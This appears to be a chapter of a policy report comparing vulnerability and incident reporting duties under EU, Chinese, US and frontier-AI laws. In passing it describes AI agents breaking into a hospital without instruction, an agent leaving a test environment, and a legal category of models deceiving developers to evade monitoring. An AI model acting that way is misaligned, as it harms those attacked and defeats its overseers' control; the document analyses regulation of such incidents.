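The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and that a company supplies commercially in the EU. Medical devices, cars and a few other products have their own rules. Article 14, on reporting, took effect on 11 September 2026 and also covers products that were already on sale.

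A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the permission of the system's owner. Without such evidence, the manufacturer does not have to report even a critical flaw, as Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains. It must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security, such as when an attacker inserts malicious code into its software updates.

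| Report | Deadline | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The attack, and the EU countries where the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | The general nature of the problem, and what the company and users can do about it |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available | Severity, impact, the remedy and anything known about the attacker |
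| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification | A detailed description, the likely cause and the remedies |

The final report on a vulnerability is required only once a remedy exists, so a company that never produces a remedy never has to file the report. The authorities can still ask the company for updates.

The reporting deadline depends on when the company becomes "aware" that someone is exploiting a flaw. According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, the European Commission's guidance treats a company as aware once a prompt first assessment makes it sufficiently certain of the exploitation. If a customer reports at 4.30 on a Friday afternoon that devices are sending out data, a notification on Monday may be late. But companies don't have to staff a weekend desk, and a message that arrives after hours and goes unnoticed doesn't start the reporting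 period.

The manufacturer reports through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team of the country where the company makes its product-security decisions. An American company with no EU base reports to the team in the country of its EU representative or, if it has none, of its main importer, distributor or group of users. The team then passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available.

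Response teams also pass information to the authorities that supervise products, which can investigate the manufacturer. In the United States, by contrast, the 2015 sharing act stops regulators from using a company's report against it. The EU Act says only that "the mere act of notification" doesn't increase liability. It could offer less protection because companies have to report anyway. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

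The manufacturer must also warn affected users. It can leave out technical details that would help attackers, but attackers can learn from even a vague warning which product to examine.

### The first months

ENISA's platform opened on the day the duty began. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a basic, English-only first version in which companies type each notification into a web form because their own systems can't send it automatically. The Act also allows voluntary reports of other flaws and near misses, but the platform won't accept them until a later version.

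EU authorities publicly reminded manufacturers of their reporting duty on 5 November, after a wave of cyberattacks on refrigeration systems, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). The authorities don't appear to have published the number of notifications they have received, or to have fined anyone. The Commission has until September 2028 to report on how well the platform works.

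According to the EU's legal database, legislators have changed the Act since 2024. In mid-November, the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave the deadlines from the original text.

### Do AI models count as products?

Whether the Act covers an AI model depends partly on how people access it. Software that people use only through a browser is not a product under the Act, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, and Penningtons Manches Cooper says the Act generally does not cover standalone cloud services either. But remote processing counts as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer is responsible for the processing.

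| What the company offers | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that people use only in a browser | Generally not |
| A phone app whose maker also runs the model behind it | Yes, and probably the hosted model too |
| A phone app that relies on another company's hosted model | The app, but probably not the model |
| A commercial program that runs a model on the user's computer | Yes |
| Model weights alone, offered for download | Unclear |

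The last row is unclear because the Act defines software as computer code, whereas weights are numbers that code loads. Even if weights count as software, the Act probably wouldn't cover those that a company releases under a free and open-source licence and doesn't make money from.

Even when the Act covers an AI product, Article 14 is poorly suited to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' developer has to report a severe incident if it affects the security of the developer's own product, but an agent that breaks into a hospital may leave that product's security intact. If the agent used a flaw in the hospital's software, the duty to report would fall on that software's maker, which would have to decide whether an agent that nobody told to attack is a "malicious actor", a term the Act doesn't define.

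Article 14 also does not cover AI companies' searches for flaws in other people's software. According to a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to compulsory notification. Anthropic can therefore send a maintainer a thousand findings without either having to report them to ENISA.

From 11 December 2027, Article 13 will apply to AI companies in one narrow case. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its own product must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. If an AI company's app contained the image library and the company's model found the false-size flaw there, the company would be legally required to tell the maintainers. The Act sets no disclosure window for this, so the company could still choose its own.

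### China's two-day rule

*Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) reports that China's internet regulator, industry ministry and police ministry issued rules on security vulnerabilities on 12 July 2021, which took effect on 1 September. The rules cover hardware and software suppliers, network operators, and platforms that collect reports of flaws from researchers.

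The rules require a supplier to patch flaws promptly and help users protect themselves. The supplier must also have a way to receive reports and keep records of them for at least six months, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. It must tell the industry ministry about a flaw within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

The main study of how this works is by Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They say that the duty applies to companies doing business in China, including foreign ones, and that it also covers flaws in products the companies merely use. Researchers may not:

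- publish a flaw before there is a patch, unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry;
- publish code that shows how to exploit the flaw;
- exaggerate how severe it is.

Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) adds that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government, and that nobody may give information about it to anyone abroad except the product's manufacturer. Cary and Del Rosso read the rules more narrowly and find no express duty on independent researchers. The difference matters little in practice, because a researcher who tells the manufacturer starts the manufacturer's own two-day deadline for reporting to the government.

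The best-known penalty concerned Log4j, a free program that many Java applications use to keep logs. Cary and Del Rosso cite a ZDNet report from December 2021 that Chinese regulators had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it failed to report a flaw in Log4j. Because Alibaba Cloud did not maintain Log4j, Cary and Del Rosso think companies must also report flaws their researchers find in other people's code. If they are right, a Chinese AI company would have to tell the ministry about every flaw its models found.

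### Where the Chinese reports go

Some fear that China's government uses the vulnerability reports its rules require to attack foreign systems. Cary and Del Rosso used the rules, the databases' websites and published membership lists to trace where the reports go.

1. A company reports a flaw to the industry ministry's database.
2. The ministry must share it with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national emergency response centre.
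3. CNCERT/CC runs a second database, whose partners receive information about flaws so that they can build it into security services.
4. Those partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They also include a military contractor that the study connects to the hacking of an American health insurer.

The documents support the finding that intelligence officers can access the reports, but how the officers use them is an inference. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with hacking missions would be "negligent" not to use this access. They also cite Microsoft's observation that Chinese hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, which Microsoft called a "likely" result of the rules. They acknowledge that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

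They are most confident about a different database, which the Ministry of State Security runs. They write that the ministry "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws it receives there for offensive use. But 151 security companies supply that database under partnership agreements, separately from the compulsory reports. The companies provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, a figure calculated from the minimum each partner must submit.

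Some evidence suggests that manufacturers get little information back. CNCERT/CC's public database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had passed researchers' findings to manufacturers, the authors argue, the flaws would have appeared in the database once the patches came out. A foreign company also told them that it received fewer reports from China after the rules began. One company's experience is weak evidence, though, and the flaws may have been missing from the database because their patches took a long time.

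Other accounts are less careful. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, says in *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* that the system "likely" sustains one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. Even without certainty, a foreign company deciding whether to comply has to assume that if it reports a flaw it can't fix for two months, an intelligence service may know about the flaw for most of that time.

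### What security experts asked Europe to change

The EU's proposal raised similar fears. On 3 October 2023, a group of security experts wrote to the EU institutions about the proposal's reporting article, then Article 11 (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements*, 2023). According to the EFF, a digital rights group that signed the letter, the 56 signatories came from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro.

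The experts objected that dozens of government agencies would get a real-time list of software with unpatched flaws. That list would carry the same risks of theft and spying as Gold Eagle's. The reports would contain few technical details, but the signatories warned that a skilled attacker can often reconstruct a flaw after learning it exists.

They also thought that early reporting would disrupt how researchers and manufacturers work together. A manufacturer might be less willing to hear about a flaw if every report led to government notifications, and researchers might then stop reporting flaws.

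| What the letter asked for | What the final Act provides |
|---|---|
| A ban on using reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attacks | No such ban in the articles on reporting |
| Reports only on flaws that have a remedy, within 72 hours of its release | Reports within 24 hours, with or without a remedy |
| An exemption for good-faith research | Only exploitation by a malicious actor counts |
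| ISO/IEC 29147 as the baseline | Article 14 doesn't mention it |

The research exemption removes most of the chilling effect. A researcher can show a manufacturer a flaw without triggering the duty to notify the government, which begins only if someone else uses the flaw in an attack.

Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but allowed some control over who sees the report. In exceptional circumstances, a response team can delay passing it to other countries, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way. In still rarer cases, ENISA at first receives only general information. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a further regulation now sets the conditions for delay. These safeguards reduce how many people know about an unpatched flaw, but they don't stop the first response team from telling its own country's intelligence service.

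The Act's recitals give the case for early reporting. Most products are sold across the EU, so a flaw exploited in one country threatens the others, and response teams need to know about it to protect hospitals, power companies and other essential services. This argument is reasonable for flaws already under attack, because at least one attacker knows about them. It would be much weaker for the unexploited flaws that China also collects, which attackers may not know about until somebody leaks them.

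### One flaw, three timetables

Suppose a company sells a photo app in the EU and China, and the app's own code has a flaw like the one in the image library. Anthropic finds the flaw and reports it to the company at noon on Monday 4 January 2027. The company confirms on 20 January that criminals are exploiting it, and Anthropic learns of the attacks the same day. A patch is ready on 1 February.

| Date | EU law | China's rules | Anthropic's policy |
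|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January: Anthropic reports the flaw | Nothing due | The two days begin | The 30-day window begins |
| 6 January | Nothing due | Report to the ministry due | Publication still set for 3 February |
| 20 January: the company confirms attacks | The 24 and 72 hours begin; the company must warn users | The ministry already knows | The window shrinks to seven days |
| 21 January | Early warning due | | |
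| 23 January | Notification due | | |
| 27 January: still no patch | | No publication without the company and the ministry | Anthropic can publish |
| 1 February: the patch comes out | The 14 days for the final report begin | Publication allowed, without attack code | |
| 15 February | Final report due | | |

The conflict begins on 6 January, when the company has to tell the Chinese government about a flaw that Anthropic's policy would still keep private. Anthropic could avoid this by not telling the company, but that would leave the company's users unprotected. It could also shorten the disclosure window for companies that do business in China, though that would give their engineers less time.

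On 20 January, the company has to warn its users in Europe. In China, a public warning could count as publishing the flaw before there is a patch, so the company would probably want the ministry's agreement first. If the ministry takes a week to reply, the company must either leave its Chinese users uninformed or risk breaking the rule.

Anthropic's seven-day period ends on 27 January, five days before the patch. Anthropic can publish because it is outside China, while a researcher in Shanghai who found the same flaw cannot. Anthropic's policy allows a seven-day extension, which would move publication to 3 February, after the patch.

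A Chinese manufacturer could face a more direct conflict. The EU would require it to describe the flaw to a European response team, but China bans giving such information to organisations abroad. According to Vumetric's summary, the only exception is for telling the product's manufacturer. Chinese regulators may well interpret the ban more narrowly, since otherwise Chinese phone makers could not sell in Europe without breaking one of the two laws.

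If the flaw were in the free image library itself, its volunteers would have no obligations to the EU, because the Act doesn't cover open-source software that nobody makes money from. But each manufacturer that learned attackers were exploiting the library in its own product would have to report separately. ENISA could receive hundreds of reports about one flaw before the people who had to fix it received a useful one.

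### Fixing, listening and telling

China's rules include duties to fix flaws, receive reports about them and tell the state. A government can impose any of these duties without the others.

| Duty | EU | China | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws | From 11 December 2027 | Since 2021 | Rushed patches, or demands that a small maintainer can't meet |
| Have a reporting channel | From 11 December 2027 | Since 2021 | A channel that nobody answers |
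| Tell the state | Since 11 September 2026, for flaws under attack | Since 2021, for all flaws | Theft or misuse of unpatched flaws |

The EU introduced the riskiest of these duties first. A manufacturer has to tell the authorities about an exploited flaw, but the Act doesn't require it to repair the flaw until December 2027, and for older products this gap will continue indefinitely. A camera that went on sale in 2025, for example, comes under the duty to fix only if its maker substantially modifies it after that date. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that the reporting duty applies even after the maker has stopped supporting the camera.

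A duty to fix vulnerabilities doesn't require a new list of undisclosed flaws, because the manufacturer already has to know about the flaw it is fixing. Signatories of the 2023 letter supported the EU's version of this duty but opposed early reports to government. However, the British rules illustrate that it is easier to check whether a manufacturer has a channel for reporting flaws than whether it repairs them on time.

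Reporting a vulnerability to the state protects users only if the state does something useful with the information. Cary and Del Rosso think China's database probably helps security companies detect attacks if the companies have access to the reports, but could not confirm that access. They advise the United States against copying the database, partly because manufacturers took only nine days on average to patch a reported flaw in 2018–2019, which leaves a government little time to help. This reason is weaker for flaws that are hard to patch, such as the one in PHP that took 71 days.

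AI makes any such database riskier. By early November 2026, Anthropic had reported more than 4,400 flaws that, as far as it knew, had not been fixed. Under a rule like China's, Anthropic alone would have given the US government more than twice as many reports of unpatched flaws as the 151 Chinese companies together must give state security in a year. Some of Anthropic's reports may have been false alarms. A law requiring AI companies to tell maintainers about flaws, and commercial maintainers to respond, would address the same flaws without collecting them in one place.

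The argument against telling the state is much weaker for AI incidents. A developer can tell the state that its agent left a test environment, whom the agent affected and which safeguard failed, and can separately report any software flaw the agent used to the software's maintainer. Anyone who stole the incident report would learn little about how to break into systems.

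## Why do most information-sharing bodies stay voluntary?

The EU and China legally require companies to report flaws to the state. The United States started by asking companies to share security information with each other. Since 1999 they have done this largely through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), usually one for each sector of the economy. No ISAC appears to have gained the power to fine its members. When Congress decided in 2022 to make reporting compulsory, it created a separate duty to report to CISA.

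### The plan of 1998

In May 1998 President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, a plan to protect services such as electricity, banking and telecommunications from attack. In a white paper on the directive, the Clinton Administration (1998) said it preferred voluntary participation and would regulate only after "a material failure of the market". It told officials to encourage companies to create a centre for sharing information but left the design to the companies. It suggested modelling the centre on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, with "non-regulatory and non-law enforcement missions".

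The government's side of the exchange was less reassuring. The administration expanded an FBI centre to receive the companies' information, so a bank that reported a break-in could end up dealing with criminal investigators. The administration also ordered studies of companies' liability and other legal obstacles to sharing. The Congressional Research Service (February 2001) still listed whether the private sector could and would cooperate as an open question.

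Banks and other financial companies formed the first information-sharing centre in October 1999. Nineteen technology companies formed another just over a year later, according to Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001). By April 2004 there were 15, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004) from GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Some centres charged fees that rose with the level of service, some belonged to trade associations, and others relied on federal grants or on members' unpaid work.

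Members exchange technical traces of attacks, attackers' methods, the flaws they exploit, the kinds of organisation they target, and advice on stopping them. Suppose a bank finds that a fake invoice has installed a program that sends data to an unfamiliar internet address. The bank gives its ISAC the address, a fingerprint of the program and a copy of the invoice. The centre removes the bank's name, compares the report with others and warns the members, which can block the address that afternoon without knowing why the bank's filter missed the invoice.

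### What auditors found

In 2004 the information-sharing centres told GAO that too few companies in each sector had joined. They also had trouble building trust and paying for their work, and members worried about how sensitive the information was and whether laws or contracts let them share it. Nineteen years later, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) examined how 14 federal agencies exchange threat information with infrastructure companies. According to MeriTalk's summary, the problems again included funding, weak relationships and "limited voluntary sharing". Nearly all the agencies had taken first steps, but all said the problems remained.

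The government was also slow to share information. Representatives of one organisation told GAO that the FBI had briefed them on a threat about five months after it was identified. Companies have less reason to report threats when the warnings they get in return arrive late.

Outsiders can't easily tell which members of an ISAC contribute, because most of the centres are private. GAO did not check the information the centres gave it in 2004. Better figures exist for Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), an exchange the Department of Homeland Security has run since 2016. AIS also depends on voluntary contributions, though it isn't an ISAC.

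The Department of Homeland Security's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) programme had 252 organisations signed up in December 2018. Six months later, only four federal agencies and six other organisations appear to have been active, according to C4ISRNET's account of an inspectors general's report. The department's inspector general called the small number of participants that share information "the primary impediment" to better data, according to SC Media's *Companies that opt out of DHS threat sharing platform*.

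A later audit found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and the threat indicators they shared fell by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the inspector general's explanation that "a key federal agency stopped sharing" because of security concerns. The 93% drop is therefore weak evidence about companies' willingness to share, but it does suggest that one contributor had supplied most of the information that everyone else was using.

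### Why companies hold back

Economists started modelling this problem soon after the first ISACs opened. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) assume that a company spends on security until another dollar would save less than a dollar in expected losses. If companies share what they learn, each can reach the same level of security for less money, but a company does better still by reading the others' reports and sending none. Without some incentive to contribute, companies go back on the agreement, and the benefits of sharing disappear.

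Competition doesn't necessarily make this worse. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) model two companies that compete on price and choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share. In their model, spending and sharing reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more when the companies are larger or their products are close substitutes. The model simplifies the market, so these results show only that close rivals can have good reasons to share.

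An example with invented numbers shows what an ISAC would need to keep its members sharing reports. Ten companies belong to the ISAC, and each has one incident to report. Each report means a loss of 5 for the company that writes it, including lawyers' time and embarrassment, and a gain of 1 for each of the other nine. If everyone shares, each company gains 9 and loses 5, which leaves it 4 better off. A company that keeps quiet while the others share is 9 better off.

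Now suppose the centre catches a silent company with probability *q* and expels it before it receives the others' reports. The company's expected gain from silence is then 9 × (1 − *q*). Its gain from sharing is 4, which matches or exceeds the gain from silence only if *q* is at least 5/9, so the centre would have to catch more than half of the silent companies.

| Arrangement | Gain from sharing | Expected gain from silence | Lowest *q* at which sharing pays |
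|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting costs 5; expulsion | 4 | 9 − 9*q* | 5/9, or 56% |
| Reporting costs 2; expulsion | 7 | 9 − 9*q* | 2/9, or 22% |
| Reporting costs 5; expulsion and a fine of 41 | 4 | 9 − 50*q* | 1/10, or 10% |

Legal protection like that in the 2015 sharing act lowers the cost of reporting, as in the second row, so a centre with a modest ability to detect violations doesn't need fines. The example covers only one round. A real company would fear expulsion more because it would expect to lose years of future reports, but a real centre would probably catch the company only after it had read many of them.

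The third row assumes that the company can't avoid the fine by resigning. This matters most for a bad incident. Suppose reporting would cost one company 20, because the incident was its own fault and customers would leave. If it shares, it loses 11 overall, so it would rather resign and neither gain nor lose anything. It would still resign even if the centre caught every silent member. A fine of 41 on members and non-members alike would make reporting worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reached 40%.

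A voluntary centre is thus likely to hear about routine attacks and miss the incidents its members most want to hide, which probably include some of the most instructive. It also has little reason to try harsher rules. Many ISACs depend on membership fees, and a centre that punished a bank for a late report might lose both the bank's fee and its future reports.

### A code without penalties

Information-sharing bodies publish too little about their members for researchers to test this directly. The American chemical industry is easier to study because factories have to report their toxic emissions to the federal government.

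After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies developed Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to take part. But for more than a decade, the association had no independent inspections and no explicit penalties for members that did badly.

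In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) found that chemical companies in a self-regulation program improved their relative environmental performance more slowly than those outside it. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. But companies with worse problems may have had more reason to join, so the slower progress might reflect which companies were members.

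Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to address that objection in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used differences in regulatory pressure to separate the programme's effect from companies' reasons for joining. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The estimate depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure affected pollution only through the decision to join, but it could plausibly have affected pollution in other ways.

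The best reply to these results comes from the same two economists, who estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents at participating plants by more than two-thirds. The difference may be that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, which gives managers their own reasons to follow good advice, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

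If this explanation is right, sharing an incident report is more like cutting pollution, because the company bears the burden while others benefit. Guidance that helps a company protect its own systems is more like accident prevention and may work well without penalties. The chemical association later made independent certification a condition of membership, so the results don't describe today's programme.

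### Codes that keep the law away

A voluntary code can also make a law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that people who want a law have to organise, inform themselves and lobby, which takes time and money. If companies give them part of what they want, the rest may not be worth the effort.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 10 to campaigners and winning it would cost them 6. They would campaign and come out 4 ahead. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth 5, the law would add only another 5, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the campaigners have no reason to fight for it. They gain 5 instead of 4, and the companies avoid stricter rules. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions in which everyone gains from this kind of self-regulation, once the cost of political campaigns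 is included.

They also found that toxic emissions fell more in American states where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. Those groups could have reduced pollution in other ways, for example by embarrassing companies in front of their customers, so the evidence is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it.

According to the theory, companies write codes when legislation is a real possibility, and they need to offer only enough to make campaigning for a law unattractive. A code may then stay voluntary partly because it works, even if a law would have achieved more. This lasts only while campaigners expect to gain little from a law, and a disaster can suddenly change that expectation.

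### The incident-reporting act of 2022

Two attacks did much to change Washington's view of voluntary cooperation. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had entered government networks through software updates from the company SolarWinds. In 2021 ransomware (malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays) led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the government had relied on voluntary cooperation and wanted a clearer picture of the threats to American networks. Fears of Russian cyberattacks after the invasion of Ukraine added urgency.

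The 2015 sharing act doesn't oblige anyone to report an incident, a gap that Congress meant the new law partly to fill, as JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* explains. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a covered organisation has to:

- report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened;
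- report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack is too small to count as a substantial incident;
- send updates when it learns something important, until it has dealt with the incident;
- keep the relevant data.

If a covered hospital concluded at noon on a Monday that ransomware had locked its records, it would have until noon on Thursday to report the attack. If it paid the ransom on Tuesday, it could report the attack and the payment together.

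The duty to report falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. If an AI company's agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to report the break-in. The same duty would apply to the AI company only if its own systems had also suffered a substantial incident, even though the company would probably know far more about the cause.

#### What silence costs

CISA can't fine a company simply for reporting late. It first asks for the missing information, and the company's answer gets the same protection as an ordinary report. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for the information, according to PolicyRisk's *Noncompliance with Required Reporting* (2026). The Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The rule must also provide procedures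 for using other available penalties, including exclusion from government contracts.

A company that reports properly gets considerable protection. Under the U.S. Code, regulators can't take action against it using information they obtained solely from its report, unless they have agreed to accept reports to CISA in place of reports to them. Nobody can use the report as evidence in court, though the company's ordinary records remain available to the other side. But if CISA has to issue a subpoena, it can pass what it learns to regulators and prosecutors, who can use it against the company. A company that expects CISA to find out anyway is therefore safer reporting honestly.

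Congress also let information-sharing organisations such as ISACs file reports for their members, though a member remains responsible if its report is late or missing. CISA must develop principles for when and how to share software flaws described in the reports, and these must be consistent with industry best practice and international standards. The compulsory scheme therefore incorporates the customs of coordinated disclosure but doesn't require any particular standard or disclosure window.

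#### Still waiting for the rule

None of these duties applies yet, because Congress left the starting date to a rule that CISA has to write. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. The expected date then slipped to May 2026, according to JD Supra, and later to September. By July CISA had held further meetings with companies. A lapse in its department's funding had delayed those meetings, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

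CISA also missed the September date and did not send the final rule to the White House for review until 1 October. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk (2026), and the government doesn't appear to have published it since. It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* notes.

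CISA estimates that the proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors (Mondaq, 2026). Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less work and better alignment with other reporting rules. In September the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into that alignment (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). The final rule may therefore cover fewer organisations than the proposal, but its text isn't public.

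### What helps a voluntary scheme become binding

The ISACs stayed voluntary, while the codes for electricity, connected devices and medical devices became law. Together with the 2022 act, these cases suggest five conditions that help a scheme become binding. There are too few cases to measure how much each condition matters.

#### A shock with a clear cause

Investigators of the 2003 blackout identified voluntary standards that power companies had broken, and Congress made such standards enforceable two years later. The SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks similarly drew attention to the government's reliance on companies to report incidents voluntarily. Legislators would have a weaker case for binding rules after a disaster with an unclear cause, since supporters of the voluntary scheme could argue that it wasn't to blame.

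The British and medical-device laws passed without a single recent disaster, so a shock isn't necessary. But a shock can make legislation much faster, and it can overcome the problem Maxwell and colleagues describe, because people will fight harder for a law once they have seen what happens without one.

#### A requirement somebody can check

An ISAC mainly wants its members to share useful information promptly, but nobody else can tell whether a member has held back something it found. In the ten-company example, *q* would be close to zero, so even a large fine would achieve little. Other rules are easier to enforce because outsiders can often detect violations. An auditor can test a power company against a reliability standard, and a British inspector can look for a contact address on a website. The 2022 act sets a reporting deadline in hours, and ransomware often leaves signs that outsiders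 notice, such as a hospital turning patients away.

Making a requirement checkable can also weaken it. The British law, for example, left out the code's recommendation that companies act on vulnerability reports in a timely manner.

#### A regulator with the power to act

For each of the three codes, the government already had an agency that could enforce the law. Congress gave CISA a much harder job in 2022. CISA had mostly worked with private companies by consent, and it had to decide which of several hundred thousand organisations would have reporting duties. More than four and a half years later, those duties still haven't begun. Funding problems and industry objections account for part of the delay, so CISA's inexperience as a regulator can't explain all of it.

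#### Large companies that want their rivals bound

A power company that follows every rule can still have a blackout because a neighbouring company doesn't, which helps explain why the industry drafted its own law. Compliance may also be relatively cheap for large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and security staff over more sales. If they already meet a standard, a law requiring it mainly raises their competitors' costs.

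But the same companies may prefer a weak code that prevents legislation, so their support for a code doesn't show whether they want binding rules. A better sign is whether they ask for penalties that would apply to themselves, as NERC's members did. Binding rules don't always need the companies' support. The 2022 act became law even though companies still dispute how many of them it should cover.

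#### A separate place to speak freely

Separating information-sharing from enforcement matters more after a reporting law passes than in getting it passed. Without that separation, the government might gain mandatory reports while companies lose a useful exchange of information. NERC keeps its information-sharing centre apart from its inspectors for this reason, and the 2022 act restricts how regulators can use a company's report. The British law doesn't need such a separation because it covers only information that companies publish anyway.

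This also helps explain why the ISACs never became regulators, even in sectors such as banking where the government already had inspectors. Their value lies in what members tell them voluntarily. Congress could get compulsory reports by giving CISA subpoena power, and it would have gained little by giving the same power to the banks' own ISAC.

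## Which AI laws already oblige developers to report?

CISA's incident-reporting rule is still unfinished, but California and the European Union already require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents. New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. In all four places the report goes to a government, and none of these laws appears to require a developer to warn a rival about a flaw they share or to tell software maintainers about flaws its model has found in their code.

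### One template, three states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026, which brought it closer to California's law but with a much shorter reporting deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois adopted SB 315 in July, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state to use the same template.

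The three laws apply to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

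- somebody accesses, alters or copies the model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers an injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during a test designed to provoke the deception.

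A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York and Illinois use the same definitions.

### The European version

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, although this figure is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 55* of the Act requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

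A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines. A company sends its first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The law firm BCLP lists the deadline for the first report as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

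A developer that refuses to sign the code must still comply with Article 55. It would have to show that it complies in some other way, whereas a signatory can point to the code. METR, which evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
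| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
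| How fast | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

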